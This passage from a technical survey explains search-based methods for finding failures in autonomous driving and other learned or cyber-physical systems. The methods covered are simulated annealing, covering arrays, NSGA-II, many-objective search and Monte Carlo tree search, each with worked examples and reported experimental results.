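The modulator rows show the pattern most clearly because only the permitted input range changes between them. As the range narrows and violations become rarer, both methods find fewer of them, but random testing declines much faster. Abbas and colleagues attribute the guided search's few misses on easy requirements to local minima. They did not use restarts, which might have helped. Neither method found violations of two other transmission requirements. None of these systems had a learned component, so the results are evidence about the search method and not about neural networks.

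### What the convergence theorems promise

Simulated annealing has mathematical guarantees, but they are of little help in predicting how a search of a few hundred runs will behave. Abbas and colleagues prove that, with a fixed temperature T and a finite set of possible inputs, the search in the long run visits each input *x* with a frequency proportional to exp(−*f*(*x*)/T), where *f*(*x*) is the input's robustness. At T = 0.5, for example, it would visit an input with robustness −1 about 55 times as often as one with robustness 1.

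This guarantee holds only in the limit of infinitely many runs. The number of runs needed to come close grows with the number of possible inputs, which is enormous when every speed and distance is a floating-point number. The guarantee is also no reason to prefer annealing to random testing, because uniform sampling will eventually hit any failing region that takes up a nonzero share of the search space.

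Other theorems show that annealing with a suitable cooling schedule reaches the global minimum if the search space is discrete, or if it is closed and bounded and the score is continuous over it. Systems that switch between modes can violate the continuity condition, because a tiny change in the input may trigger a gear change and make the score jump. Testers had been using annealing on such systems without a proof that covered them, a gap that Abbas and Fainekos (2012) addressed in *Convergence proofs for Simulated Annealing falsification of safety properties*. Maciejowski and co-authors had earlier reformulated annealing so that it has a guarantee after finitely many steps, even for continuous variables, though the number of steps can still be far larger than any simulation budget.

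Simulated annealing is practical because it needs only one number per run, without a gradient or access to the simulator's internal state, and stores only the current input and the best one so far. But it keeps no record of the other promising regions it has passed through, and usually ends with a single failure. The runs within a search have to happen in sequence, so ten machines can run ten separate searches but can't easily make one search ten times faster. Corso and colleagues note that long runs are also difficult, because annealing has to optimise the whole run at once.

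### Covering arrays for models and colours

Annealing also needs a sensible definition of neighbouring tests. A test with a pedestrian walking at 1.6 m/s is a neighbour of the same test at 1.5 m/s, but no small change turns a van into a hatchback. A program could number the car models from 1 to 5, but the order would be arbitrary, so the score for model 3 would not help predict the score for model 4.

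A covering array deals with such categorical parameters by spreading the tests over their combinations. A covering array of strength *t* is a list of tests in which, for any *t* parameters, every combination of their values appears at least once. Suppose a tester wants to vary the model of a parked car, its colour and the colour of a pedestrian's trousers, with two options each. There are eight combinations, but four tests cover every pair:

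| Test | Car model | Car colour | Trousers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hatchback | White | White |
| 2 | Hatchback | Blue | Blue |
| 3 | Van | White | Blue |
| 4 | Van | Blue | White |

Any two columns contain all four possible pairs. If the detector fails whenever a white car stands near white trousers, test 1 will expose it. But if it fails only when the car is also a van, these four tests will miss the failure, because none of them combines a white van with white trousers. A strength-three array would catch it, but with three parameters that means running all eight combinations.

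The savings grow quickly with the number of parameters, because each test covers many pairs of parameter values. *Simulation-based Adversarial Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (Tuncali, Fainekos and colleagues, 2018) used 16 parameters, so each test contained 120 pairs. Twelve parameters had five values each, three had four and one had two, which makes about 31 billion combinations but only 2,562 pairs. An array of 47 tests covered every pair. At least 25 tests were needed, because any two of the five-valued parameters have 25 pairs of values between them and each test includes only one of those pairs.

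Finding the smallest possible array is a research problem, which *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays* (2025) addresses. Testers normally use a generator that produces a reasonably small array. Tuncali and colleagues used ACTS. *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026) lists another generator, CASA, which uses simulated annealing to build the array itself.

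The usual argument for small strengths is that most software faults involve few parameters. Tuncali and colleagues cite studies in which combinations of two to four inputs exposed more than 90% of software failures. The figure makes sense for conventional code, where a fault often appears only when a condition on two or three variables is met. A neural network has no such conditions, and its output can depend on the whole image, so the same percentage may not apply.

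Combinations of properties may still matter for object detectors. In a 2019 study by Tuncali and colleagues, a detector found both a car and a pedestrian when the car and the pedestrian's trousers were blue. When the car and trousers were white, it missed the car. With a different model of white car and the same white trousers, it found the car but missed the pedestrian. The car's color alone does not explain these failures, and an engineer who varied one property at a time might not notice the pattern.

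### Three strategies for finding near-misses

Tuncali and colleagues' testing framework, Sim-ATAV, connects S-TaLiRo to Webots, an open-source robot simulator. Webots renders the view from a camera on the car, a neural network called SqueezeDet detects cars and pedestrians in the images, and a controller drives the car. In the 2018 version, the controller held a constant throttle until it predicted a collision. It then braked as hard as it could and, if the collision was close, also steered away.

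The test scenario was set on a one-way street with parked cars on both sides and a vehicle stopped at a crossing. A pedestrian walked out between two cars, crossed most of the road and turned back. The tester could vary the colours and models of five vehicles, the colours of the pedestrian's shirt and trousers, the presence of fog, the pedestrian's speed and the starting positions of two vehicles.

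Collisions were easy to find with such a simple controller, so the researchers looked for what they call glancing cases, in which the car barely hits something or barely misses it. These cases lie on the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, where a better system is more likely to have been able to avoid the collision. To find them, the search minimised the absolute value of the robustness, aiming for zero instead of the lowest possible value.

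They compared three strategies, each with 20 trials of 200 simulations:

- Random testing drew all 16 parameters at random in every run.
- Array plus random testing ran the 47 array tests first. It then kept the colours, models and fog from the test closest to zero and drew the three continuous parameters at random. After at most 50 runs it moved on to the next-best test, until it had used the remaining 153 runs.
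- Array plus annealing did the same, but used simulated annealing for the three continuous parameters.

The covering array with simulated annealing got closest to zero on average, followed by the array with random testing and then random testing alone. Tuncali and colleagues plotted the result as fitted curves, without a table of values or a statistical test, so the order is clearer than the size of the differences. The comparison also measures only how close the best run came to the boundary, not how many failures each strategy found or how varied they were.

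The advantage probably didn't come from covering more pairs, because the full budget of 200 random tests would leave, on average, less than one of the 2,562 pairs untried. The array covered every pair in 47 runs, whereas 47 random tests would miss about 310 on average. The remaining 153 runs could then be used to examine the most promising settings more closely.

One example shows how the two methods complement each other. In a covering-array test, the detector missed a white vehicle ahead, but the car steered around it in time. Simulated annealing then varied only the positions and the pedestrian's speed, with all colours and models unchanged, and found a run in which the same detection failure led to a rear-end collision.

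### The 2019 experiments

For the 2019 study, the researchers added radar and lidar, wrote the five requirements described earlier, and tested three new scenarios. In the first, with only the camera active, a pedestrian steps out in front of a parked car while the test car approaches at 10 to 30 m/s. The search could vary the speeds of the test car and the pedestrian, the test car's position in its lane, the parked car's model and colour, and the colour of the pedestrian's clothes.

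The mixed-strength array covered every three-way combination of the two speeds, the lane position and the car model, which the researchers expected to matter most, and every pair among the other parameters. This took 195 simulations, which served for three requirements because the program could compute each requirement's robustness from the same recorded run. For each requirement, annealing then started from the passing tests with the lowest robustness and used up to 300 more simulations to try to turn them into failures.

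In the other two scenarios, the search used annealing alone and stopped at the first failure. In one, the test car turns left at a junction while an oncoming car runs a red light. In the other, both the test car and an oncoming car turn left.

| Scenario | Requirement | Simulations | Violations | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | No collision | 195 array + 300 annealing | 67 + 5 | 2 h 10 min + 3 h 33 min |
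| Pedestrian | Timely detection | same 195 + 300 annealing | 65 + 8 | same + 3 h 35 min |
| Pedestrian | No sensor fault leading to a crash | same 195 + 300 annealing | 67 + 12 | same + 3 h 34 min |
| Red light | No sensor fault leading to a crash | 58 annealing | 1 | 2 h 3 min |
| Two left turns | No needless braking | 232 annealing | 1 | 9 h 40 min |

A simulation took about 40 seconds in the first scenario and more than two minutes in the other two, which used more sensors. One desktop computer can handle all of these searches, although the last would have run overnight.

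A run can violate the sensor-fault requirement only if it contains a collision, so the 67 collisions and the 67 crashes after a sensor fault are almost certainly the same runs. Every crash in the array tests therefore seems to have come shortly after the camera system missed or misplaced something, which makes perception the first place to look for a cause. Some of the crashes may have been hard to avoid even without a sensor fault, because the researchers timed the scenario so that the car was 1.4 seconds away when the pedestrian was directly in front of it. At 30 m/s that is 42 m, and a car braking at 8 m/s² needs about 56 m to stop.

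The single failures from the other scenarios are more specific, and an engineer can trace each to a particular part of the software. In the red-light scenario, the test car misjudged the position of the oncoming car, predicted no collision, and braked too late. The researchers had chosen the sensor-fault requirement for this scenario because ordinary collisions were easy to find but often unavoidable. In the scenario with two left turns, the car released its brakes three times, at 5.46, 5.60 and 5.85 seconds, although no collision was coming.

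The contribution of annealing is harder to judge because the 2019 study did not include random testing. In the pedestrian scenario, 34% of the array tests ended in a collision. If random tests failed at a similar rate, 300 of them would have produced about 100 collisions, compared with the 5 that annealing added. The comparison is a little unfair because annealing served a different purpose. It started from seven tests that had passed and found five new failures near them. This is useful for locating the boundary between safe and unsafe behaviour, but it is an inefficient way to collect failures in a system that fails this often.

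The 58 and 232 simulations are also difficult to interpret without a baseline. Random testing would have an even chance of finding a failure within 58 runs if 1.2% of the search space led to failures, and within 232 runs if 0.3% did, but nobody measured those shares. Each figure comes from a single search, and another search with a different random seed might have taken far fewer or far more runs.

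The failure rates come from a weak test vehicle. Tuncali and colleagues deliberately used simple software for detection, planning and control because they wanted to evaluate the testing method, not a real car. They suggest that replacing these parts with production software would be straightforward. A better car would fail less often, and judging by the results on the transmission and the modulator, annealing should then have a larger advantage over random testing. The 2019 experiments don't test this.

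### Recent uses on learned systems

A more recent study applied annealing to a full driving system and did include random testing. Zhou (2025), in *Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios*, tested Baidu's Apollo 7.0 in a rear-end scenario based on records of real crashes in China, in which Apollo follows a car that slows down. The search varied both cars' speeds, the gap between them and the front car's braking. Rounding these values to fixed steps gave 60,480 possible scenarios. Each run was scored by its shortest time to collision, where time to collision is the distance between the cars divided by their closing speed.

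Zhou's method keeps annealing's acceptance rule but adds several features. It records every scenario it has tried and never repeats one. It takes small steps after a crash and much larger ones when the current scenario is safe. It also tracks which kinds of change have worked, such as reducing the gap, and makes them more often. When the temperature reaches its lower limit, the program resets it and keeps searching for more crashes instead of stopping at the first.

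| Method | Share of tests that crashed | Share of known crash scenarios found |
|---|---|---|
| Full annealing method | 23.02% | 96.83% |
| Same method without the neighbourhood search | 13.61% | 78.09% |
| Genetic algorithm | 13.47% | 77.25% |
| Random testing | 4.37% | 25.05% |

The last column counts a crash scenario as known if any of the four methods found it. Zhou reports 11,000 tests for each method, so each method's improvement over random testing should be the same in both columns. The genetic algorithm did 3.1 times as well by both measures, but the full method did 5.3 times as well by the first and 3.9 times by the second. The full method may therefore have run fewer tests than the others, which would make its efficiency more impressive but its total number of crashes smaller than the first column suggests.

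Either way, the lead over random testing is large. Much of that lead came from the additions, since the first two rows differ even though both methods use the same annealing rule. Zhou does not report repeated trials, and the braking of the car in front varies randomly even within one scenario, so some differences between methods could be due to chance. The search also covered only four numbers on a straight, dry road, so its results are weak evidence about harder scenarios.

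Researchers have applied covering arrays to neural networks in several ways besides varying a driving scene. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), a survey, describes DeepCT, which is designed to cover combinations of neuron activations. This takes a lot of computation for large models because the number of combinations grows so fast. Another method divides a generative model's internal space of image features into regions and uses a covering array to choose which combinations of regions to sample.

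*TestifAI* (2026) considers images with several perturbations at once, each at one of several severity levels. A pairwise array includes every combination of severities for any two perturbations and leaves the rest unconstrained. The paper points out that earlier work of this kind aimed for varied inputs but did not model how the perturbations interact to change the network's behaviour.

The guarantee also depends on how the tester divides the input into parameters, as *M$^3$-Test* (2026) explains for models that answer questions about images. Suppose there are four kinds of image change and four kinds of question change, each at three strengths. If the tester treats "image change" and "question change" as two parameters with 12 values each, covering every pair takes all 144 combinations. If kind and strength are separate parameters, 16 tests are enough. Both sets achieve full pairwise coverage,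 but the smaller one leaves out 128 combinations.

*M$^3$-Test* therefore runs the complete set as a reference and checks which failures a reduced set misses. It judges a test set by the wrong answers it exposes on questions that the model answers correctly without the changes. Earlier research on neuron coverage supports judging test sets by the failures they expose, because test sets that activated more of a network's neurons were not always better at finding defects.

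## Multiobjective search

Simulated annealing needs a single score for each run, but a tester may care about several things, such as how close the parking car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was moving. A multiobjective search keeps a separate score for each. It returns a set of tests with different trade-offs between these scores, rather than one best test.

### Why one score may not be enough

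Some failures require several conditions to hold at the same time. A car may do no harm if it creeps to within 20 cm of a pedestrian, or if it passes at full speed 5 m away. The dangerous runs combine a short distance with a high speed, so a search that optimizes only one of the two can settle on harmless runs. A system may also have several requirements, and merging them into one score can let one requirement mask progress on another, as happened with engine speed and road speed.

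Another conflict is between how badly the system fails and how realistic the test is. A search that optimises only for failure can add noise to an image until nobody could recognise it, and an engineer learns little when a classifier fails on such an image. The useful failures come from small or plausible changes, and they are usually less severe.

One solution is to combine both goals in a single score. In *Constrained Co-evolutionary Differential Metamorphic Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach*, Yousefizadeh, Gu and colleagues (2025) looked for scenarios in which two versions of a driving system behave differently, and penalised scenarios that were far from recorded driving conditions. Testers can adjust the weight of this penalty, but they have to choose it before the search starts, when they don't yet know how much realism they would have to give up to find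 a more serious failure.

### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose five tests of the parking system give the results below. A shorter distance and a higher speed are both more dangerous. A weighted sum combines them into the score distance − *w* × speed, where the weight *w* sets how much the speed counts. The test with the lowest score is rated the most dangerous.

| Test | Closest distance | Speed at that moment | Score, *w* = 0.2 | Score, *w* = 0.35 | Score, *w* = 1 |
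|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 m | 0.5 m/s | **0.10** | 0.025 | −0.3 |
| B | 0.5 m | 1.5 m/s | 0.20 | **−0.025** | −1.0 |
| C | 0.6 m | 1.2 m/s | 0.36 | 0.18 | −0.6 |
| D | 1.0 m | 2.8 m/s | 0.44 | 0.02 | **−1.8** |
| E | 1.2 m | 2.0 m/s | 0.80 | 0.50 | −0.8 |

A different test scores best at each weight. B scores best only when *w* is between 0.30 and about 0.38, so a tester could easily miss it. If B's distance were 0.55 m instead of 0.5 m, it would not score best at any weight, even though no other test would be both closer and faster.

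Pareto dominance compares tests without weighting the objectives. One test dominates another if it is at least as dangerous on every objective and strictly more dangerous on at least one. B dominates C because the car came closer and was moving faster in B. D dominates E for the same reason. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because the car came closer in A but was moving faster in B. The tests that no other test dominates form the Pareto front, which consists of A, B and D.

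Changing the units does not affect dominance. If the tester records distance in centimetres, B still dominates C, but the weighted sum would need a new *w*.

The front can include passing runs and omit failing ones. Suppose the oracle fails any run in which the car comes within 0.7 m of the pedestrian at more than 1 m/s. Then B and C fail, while A and D pass. The front still includes A because it came closest and D because it was fastest. It omits C because B came closer and was moving faster. This is why Sorokin and colleagues questioned how well a Pareto search covers the failing region.

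### NSGA-II step by step

The most common multiobjective method in this field is NSGA-II, the second version of the non-dominated sorting genetic algorithm, which Kalyanmoy Deb and colleagues published in 2002. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of test inputs and creates new ones by combining and altering them. NSGA-II works as follows:

1. Draw a starting population, for example 100 test inputs, and run them all.
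2. Choose parents. Pick two tests at random and keep the better one, then do the same for the second parent.
3. Apply crossover, which mixes the parents' values. If their pedestrians start walking at 2.0 and 3.0 seconds, the two children might start at 2.1 and 2.9 seconds.
4. Apply mutation, which shifts some of the children's values by a small random amount.
5. When there are as many children as there are tests in the population, run the children and pool both groups.
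6. Sort the pool into fronts. The first front contains every test that no other test dominates. Set those tests aside, and the tests that nothing dominates among the rest form the second front, and so on.
7. Fill the next population from the first front, then the second, until a front no longer fits. From that front, keep the tests with the largest crowding distance. Return to step 2.

In the parking example, the first front contains A, B and D, and the second contains C and E. "Better" in step 2 means being on an earlier front or, within the same front, being in a less crowded place.

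The crowding distance measures how isolated a test is from its neighbours on the front. For each objective, the program divides the gap between the test's two neighbours by the front's full range on that objective, then adds up the results. It gives tests at the ends of the front an infinite distance, so it keeps them.

Suppose a new test F comes within 0.4 m at 1.4 m/s. It joins the first front between A and B, with a crowding distance of (0.5 − 0.2)/0.8 + (1.5 − 0.5)/2.3, or about 0.81. B now lies between F and D, which gives it a crowding distance of (1.0 − 0.4)/0.8 + (2.8 − 1.4)/2.3, or about 1.36. If the next population has room for only three of the four, F drops out because it has the lowest crowding distance, and B still covers that part of the front.

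Unlike annealing, this search can use many machines, because all the children in a generation can run at the same time. It also keeps exploring several promising regions at once. But each generation requires a full population of runs, which uses a lot of computing time when a simulation takes minutes.

### Guiding NSGA-II with decision trees

Ben Abdessalem, Nejati and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Vision-Based Control Systems Using Learnable Evolutionary Algorithms*, worked with the company IEE to test an automated emergency braking system that uses a camera to recognise pedestrians. They counted a run as a failure if three things happened together:

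- the pedestrian came within 50 cm of the sensors' field of view
- the system was more than 50% certain that it had detected a pedestrian
- the car hit the pedestrian at more than 30 km/h

Each condition supplied one objective, so the search looked for crashes in which the system had recognised the pedestrian but still failed to prevent a fast collision.

Each test input had nine variables. Four described the road and weather, and five described the speeds of the car and pedestrian and the pedestrian's position and direction. The same group's earlier study, *Testing Advanced Driver Assistance Systems using Multi-objective Search and Neural Networks*, varied only the movements and used neural networks to save simulator time. The road and weather variables alone allow 11,242 combinations, and simulating each once would take more than nine days at 1.2 minutes per simulation. The researchers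 chose the 100 starting tests to cover as many pairs of road and weather values as possible, which is the idea behind covering arrays.

They then added decision trees to the search. A decision tree sorts tests into groups by checking one condition at a time, such as whether the pedestrian moves faster than 7.2 km/h. After some generations of NSGA-II, the program labels every test so far as a failure or a pass and fits a tree to the labels. It treats each group in which most tests fail as a critical region, runs five more generations of NSGA-II inside each region, and fits a new tree. Fitting the trees needs no extra simulations because it reuses the search's existing results.

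In one early decision tree, 21% of 1,200 tests were failures. After three splits, one group contained 230 tests, of which 69% were failures. In these tests, the road curved with a radius of 10 to 40 m and the pedestrian moved at 7.2 km/h or more within a certain range of directions.

The researchers ran plain NSGA-II and the version with trees 15 times each, for 24 hours per run. Over all runs, plain NSGA-II produced 411 distinct failures and the version with trees produced 731, or 78% more. The critical regions shrank from an average of 17.2% of the search space in the first trees to 3.5% in the last. The last trees classified 89% of the failures correctly, up from 50%, but the researchers measured this on the tests they had used to build the trees, so it does not show how well a tree would predict new failures. They did not compare either method with random testing.

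The trees also gave engineers a description of when the system fails. Three IEE engineers found the regions easy to understand. Curved roads, for example, are dangerous because a camera sees pedestrians late on a bend. Early results had not shown curved roads as dangerous, and the researchers found an error in the sensor's time-to-collision output that had caused some collisions to count as passes.

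NSGA-II's population can also fill up with variants of a few failures. In *An LLM-Empowered Adaptive Evolutionary Algorithm For Multi-Component Deep Learning Systems*, Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) addressed this by using difference from earlier tests as an objective, alongside closeness to a safety violation. They also had GPT-4 write the starting population and propose new tests, unlike those already found, whenever the best tests stopped changing.

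In five 24-hour runs on Baidu's Apollo driving software, their method found 10 types of violation and needed 12 tests per violation on average. MOSAT, an earlier method built on NSGA-II, found 6 types and needed 62 tests per violation. The proposals during the search explain most of the added variety. Without them, the new method found only 6 types, but it still found all 10 when it kept them and started from a random population. They explain only part of the gain in efficiency, because the version without them needed only 24 tests per violation. Unlike MOSAT, that version still adjusted its crossover and mutation rates to the scores.

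### Many objectives and archives

Dominance becomes less useful as the number of objectives grows. Suppose two random tests have independent scores on *m* objectives. The first beats the second on all of them with probability (1/2)^*m*, so the chance that either dominates the other is 2 × (1/2)^*m*. That chance is 50% with two objectives, about 6% with five, and 0.2% with ten. With many objectives, almost every test lands on the first front, so the search can no longer use the fronts to choose which tests to keep.

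Testers with many requirements also have little use for compromises. A test that nearly breaks ten requirements is less useful than one that breaks a single requirement, even if it stays far from breaking the others. Many-objective test generators therefore treat each requirement as a separate target. When they find a test that breaks a requirement, they save it in an archive and stop working on that requirement.

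In *Testing Autonomous Cars for Feature Interaction Failures using Many-Objective Search*, Ben Abdessalem, Panichella and colleagues (2018) built such a generator, FITEST, to test two versions of SafeDrive, a partly self-driving system from IEE. SafeDrive's four features are cruise control, traffic-sign recognition, pedestrian protection and emergency braking. Several features can send commands to the brakes or throttle at once, and an integration component selects which command to apply. If cruise control sends a command to accelerate just as a pedestrian steps out, and the component applies it, the car may hit the pedestrian even though each feature worked as designed.

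The researchers wrote five safety requirements, covering collisions with pedestrians, collisions with cars, stop signs, speed limits and following distance. They then set one target for every pair of a requirement and a branch in the integration component's code. IEE keeps the code confidential, but ten branches, for example, would give 50 targets. Each target has its own score from 0 to 3:

| Score | What the run has achieved |
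|---|---|
| Above 2, up to 3 | It has not yet reached the branch |
| Above 1, up to 2 | It has reached the branch, but the component has not replaced the responsible feature's command with a less safe one |
| Above 0, up to 1 | The component has made such a replacement, but the car still meets the requirement |
| 0 | The car has broken the requirement as well |

Within each stage, the score falls as the run gets closer to the next stage, so the search can make progress on a target long before any run comes close to an accident.

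FITEST starts with as many tests as there are targets. In each generation, it creates new tests by crossover and mutation, then keeps the test closest to each target not yet hit. One test may be the closest to several targets, so the population is often smaller than the number of targets, and it tends to shrink as targets move to the archive. A smaller population needs fewer simulations. MOSA, an earlier many-objective generator that keeps its population fixed at 50 by default, took more than 24 hours to run ten generations. FITEST also compares tests on one target at a time, so large values for one requirement don't obscure small changes in another.

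The researchers measured the value of the three-stage score by also running FITEST with two simpler scores. The failure-based score left out the replacement stage, and the coverage-based score rewarded only reaching branches. Each version of the search ran 20 times for 12 hours on each system. The table gives the average number of interaction failures, meaning violations that disappeared when the responsible feature ran alone.

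| Score | SafeDrive version 1 | SafeDrive version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Three-stage | 5.9 | 7.2 |
| Failure-based | 2.1 | 2.8 |
| Coverage-based | 0.4 | 1.8 |

Every search reached all the branches, so a search can achieve full code coverage and still find almost no failures. The table may understate how well the failure-based score works, because the count leaves out faults inside a single feature. All three searches used the same algorithm, so the comparison supports the choice of targets but doesn't show whether FITEST beats NSGA-II or random testing.

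IEE's engineers reviewed four randomly chosen failures from this set. They had not known about any of the four, agreed that interactions were the cause, and saw ways to fix the integration rules. Ben Abdessalem's thesis, *Effective Testing Of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems*, also presents a many-objective search that automatically locates and repairs errors in such rules.

### Severe failures from small changes

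Three studies from 2026 use multiobjective search to balance the damage to a learned component against the size of the change that causes it. They differ on how much the Pareto front itself contributes.

In *TESTNAV*, Arif, Hartung and colleagues (2026) applied four kinds of change at once to a model's inputs, each at one of six levels including "none". For images, the changes were noise, blur, brightness and pixelation. For text and code, they included typos, synonyms and added whitespace. The two objectives were the drop in the model's performance and the similarity of the changed inputs to the originals. Four changes at six levels make 1,296 combinations, few enough that the researchers ran them all and found the true Pareto front, which had between 12 and 30 members.

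They then measured how quickly NSGA-II found the members of that front. The baselines were random search and two searches that used the smaller of the two objectives as a single score: a greedy search that moved to the best neighbour, and a genetic algorithm. In the table, a score of 1 would mean finding the whole front almost immediately, and random search scores about 0.5.

| Task and similarity measure | NSGA-II | Greedy, one score | Genetic, one score | Random |
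|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classification, SSIM | **0.704** | 0.557 | 0.540 | 0.510 |
| Image classification, KID | **0.686** | 0.464 | 0.552 | 0.503 |
| Paraphrase detection, chrF | 0.646 | 0.638 | **0.693** | 0.526 |
| Paraphrase detection, BERT-F1 | 0.651 | **0.782** | 0.707 | 0.514 |
| Code generation (HumanEval), chrF | 0.729 | 0.742 | **0.753** | 0.502 |
| Code generation (HumanEval), BERT-F1 | 0.730 | **0.783** | 0.767 | 0.522 |
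| Code generation (MBPP), chrF | **0.697** | 0.681 | 0.640 | 0.514 |
| Code generation (MBPP), BERT-F1 | 0.690 | **0.751** | 0.631 | 0.490 |

NSGA-II always beat random search, but it came first in only three of the eight rows. At best, it recovered the whole front 2.15 times faster than a baseline that also recovered it. It had to try between 36% and 89% of all combinations to find the whole front, so it sometimes saved little over trying them all.

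Arif and colleagues conclude that Pareto search helps when the front is broad. The image results fit this conclusion, with a front of 27 members, but greedy search won on the largest front, which had 30. The baselines were also at a disadvantage, because the researchers tuned NSGA-II on these tasks and gave the genetic algorithm NSGA-II's settings.

A search that maximised similarity alone, without using the model's errors, scored between 0.612 and 0.771. Its best result was higher than any of NSGA-II's, so on at least one task the second objective did not speed up the search. Maximising damage alone scored much lower, between 0.185 and 0.384.

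The second study, *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026), tested a network that steers a small wheeled robot around a track using camera images. It searched for patches of noise that change the steering as much as possible while altering as few pixels as possible. The same patches had to work across 51 representative images. The search kept an archive of up to 20 nondominated tests and created each new candidate by changing one of them, instead of using NSGA-II.

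The search also used Integrated Gradients, an explanation method that estimates how much each pixel contributes to the network's steering output. The program summed these estimates over all 51 images and placed patches more often in the influential areas.

The baseline placed patches at random and selected its Pareto front only at the end. Both methods ran 30 times, trying 1,000 candidates per run, and the researchers then tested the resulting patches in a driving simulator. With the guided search, a median of 70.0% of the patches in a run's archive made the robot leave the track, compared with 53.85% for the baseline.

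The guided search also had a higher median hypervolume, 0.73 compared with 0.65. Hypervolume measures the quality of a front as the area of results that its members dominate, up to a fixed worst point. In the parking example, with 1.5 m and 0 m/s as the worst point, the front A, B and D covers an area of 2.3. Without B, it covers 1.8. Sohail and colleagues computed hypervolume from the number of pixels changed and the time until the robot left the track, both scaled to run from 0 to 1.

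Most of the gain seems to come from the explanations. Without explanations, an archive search over all 51 images had a success rate of 57.5%, not significantly different from the baseline's. The guided search also took longer, about 5,900 seconds per run compared with 3,750 for the baseline. In the same time, the baseline could have tried over 50% more candidates.

The third study, *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software* (Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues, 2026), has the clearest comparison with random search. It tested three networks that find screws for a robot at the Danish Technological Institute. A robot that misjudges a screw can damage the laptop. Each test adds a soft-edged spot of colour near the screws in a photograph to imitate subtle changes, such as in lighting. NSGA-II minimised three objectives: the network's confidence in its correct detections,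 the overlap between the detected and true positions, and the size and strength of the spot.

NSGA-II and random search each had 20,000 evaluations for each image in each run. This is far more than is possible with a driving simulator, since each evaluation only passes one image through the network. The table shows how many of the resulting spots caused an error, such as a missed screw or a wrong label.

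| Network's training images | NSGA-II | Random search |
|---|---|---|
| Black screws only | 26.3% | 9.9% |
| Screws and other objects | 23.3% | 6.4% |
| Screws, other objects and fixtures | 10.4% | 1.5% |

NSGA-II's rates were about 2.7 to 6.9 times as high, and its successful spots were smaller or fainter on average. Most of its spots still caused no error, partly because a spot too faint to affect the network can stay on the Pareto front if no other spot is smaller.

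These photographs came from the networks' own training data. On 25 new photographs, both methods caused more errors in the first two networks. For the network trained only on black screws, the error rates were 42.9% with NSGA-II and 24.3% with random testing, so NSGA-II's advantage fell to less than twofold. For the network trained with fixtures, the rates were 15.2% and 0.7%. This fits the pattern from simulated annealing, where guided search gains most over random testing when failures are rare.

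## Monte Carlo tree search over input sequences

Simulated annealing and NSGA-II treat a test input as a list of numbers in no particular order. When the test is a 30-second drive, the numbers are ordered in time, and the early ones limit the effect the later ones can have. A car that is barely moving after 24 seconds is unlikely to exceed a 120 km/h limit in the last six. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) uses this order. It builds a test one step at a time, as a path through a tree of choices, and concentrates its runs on branches that have done well or that it has hardly tried. The method is best known from computer Go, where each level of the tree is a move.

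### A tree of throttle and brake settings

In their 2018 work on two-layered falsification, Zhang and colleagues applied MCTS to a simulated car with an automatic transmission. The search controls the throttle, from 0 to 100, and the brake, from 0 to 325. They divided the 30-second drive into five six-second intervals and held both inputs constant within each, so a test input consists of ten numbers.

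Each level of the tree covers one interval. The throttle range has three equal parts and the brake range has five, so every node has 15 branches. Each branch stands for a region of settings, such as a throttle between 67 and 100 with a brake between 0 and 65. A path through all five levels picks a region for every interval. The full tree has 813,616 nodes, and the search visits at most a few dozen of them.

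All the tests below a node begin in roughly the same way, so a good result from one is a reason to try other endings. Ernst, Zhang and Sedwards (2018), in *Fast Falsification of Hybrid Systems using Probabilistically Adaptive Input*, point out that optimisers that adjust the whole input at once make no use of the fact that a good result depends on a good beginning.

The dependence matters for the requirement that a car violates by reaching 100 and then braking to 65. A local search gets stuck on this requirement because it has to make both changes at once. If a branch keeps the throttle high and the brake off for long enough, the car passes 100 in every test below that branch. The score then depends only on the final speed, which a local search can lower step by step.

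### Selection, expansion, playout and back-propagation

The search repeats four steps:

1. Selection. Start at the root and follow the branch with the best selection score at each node, until you reach a node that still has untried branches.
2. Expansion. Add one of the untried branches to the tree, chosen at random.
3. Playout. Complete the test and run it, to find out how good the new branch is.
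4. Back-propagation. Pass the result up the path to the root, and add one to the visit count of each node on the way.

In Go, a playout finishes the game with random moves. Zhang and colleagues instead use a local optimiser, the second of their two layers. The tree selects the regions, and the optimiser spends 5 to 15 seconds setting exact values. It must stay inside those regions for intervals the path already covers, but it can use the full range of throttle and brake for later intervals. The lowest robustness it finds becomes the value R of the new node.

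Each node above then takes the lowest R among its children. *Evaluating Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Property Falsification on Hybrid Systems* describes the usual version of MCTS, in which a node estimates the average reward of the playouts below it. An average makes sense in Go because a good move has to work against many replies. But a tester needs only one failing run, so a branch with one near miss and many safe runs is worth more than a branch whose runs are all mediocre.

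The search stops as soon as a run has negative robustness. If the tree uses up its visits without finding one, the optimiser searches for a final 300 seconds inside the regions of the most promising path.

The selection score of a branch is

(1 − R/Rmax) + c√(2 ln N / n)

where R is the lowest robustness found in the branch, Rmax is the highest R of any node in the tree, N is the number of visits to the parent node, and n is the number of visits to the branch. The first term rewards exploitation, because it grows as R falls towards zero. The second rewards exploration, because it is large for a branch with few visits. The constant c sets the balance between them.

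Suppose N is 10, Rmax is 40, and the search has to choose between two branches:

| | Branch 1 | Branch 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest robustness, R | 20 | 30 |
| Visits, n | 6 | 3 |
| 1 − R/Rmax | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| √(2 ln N / n) | 0.88 | 1.24 |
| Score with c = 0.2 | **0.68** | 0.50 |
| Score with c = 1 | 1.38 | **1.49** |

With c at 0.2, the search returns to branch 1, which has come closer to a failure, but with c at 1, it tries branch 2, which it has explored less. The choice switches when c is about 0.69.

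The search can still select a branch it passes over now, because that branch's second term grows slowly while the search is elsewhere. If neither R changes and c stays at 0.2, the search will not return to branch 2 until the 57th visit to the parent node. Zhang and colleagues allowed 20 to 40 visits in their main experiment, so in practice a low c can rule out a branch permanently.

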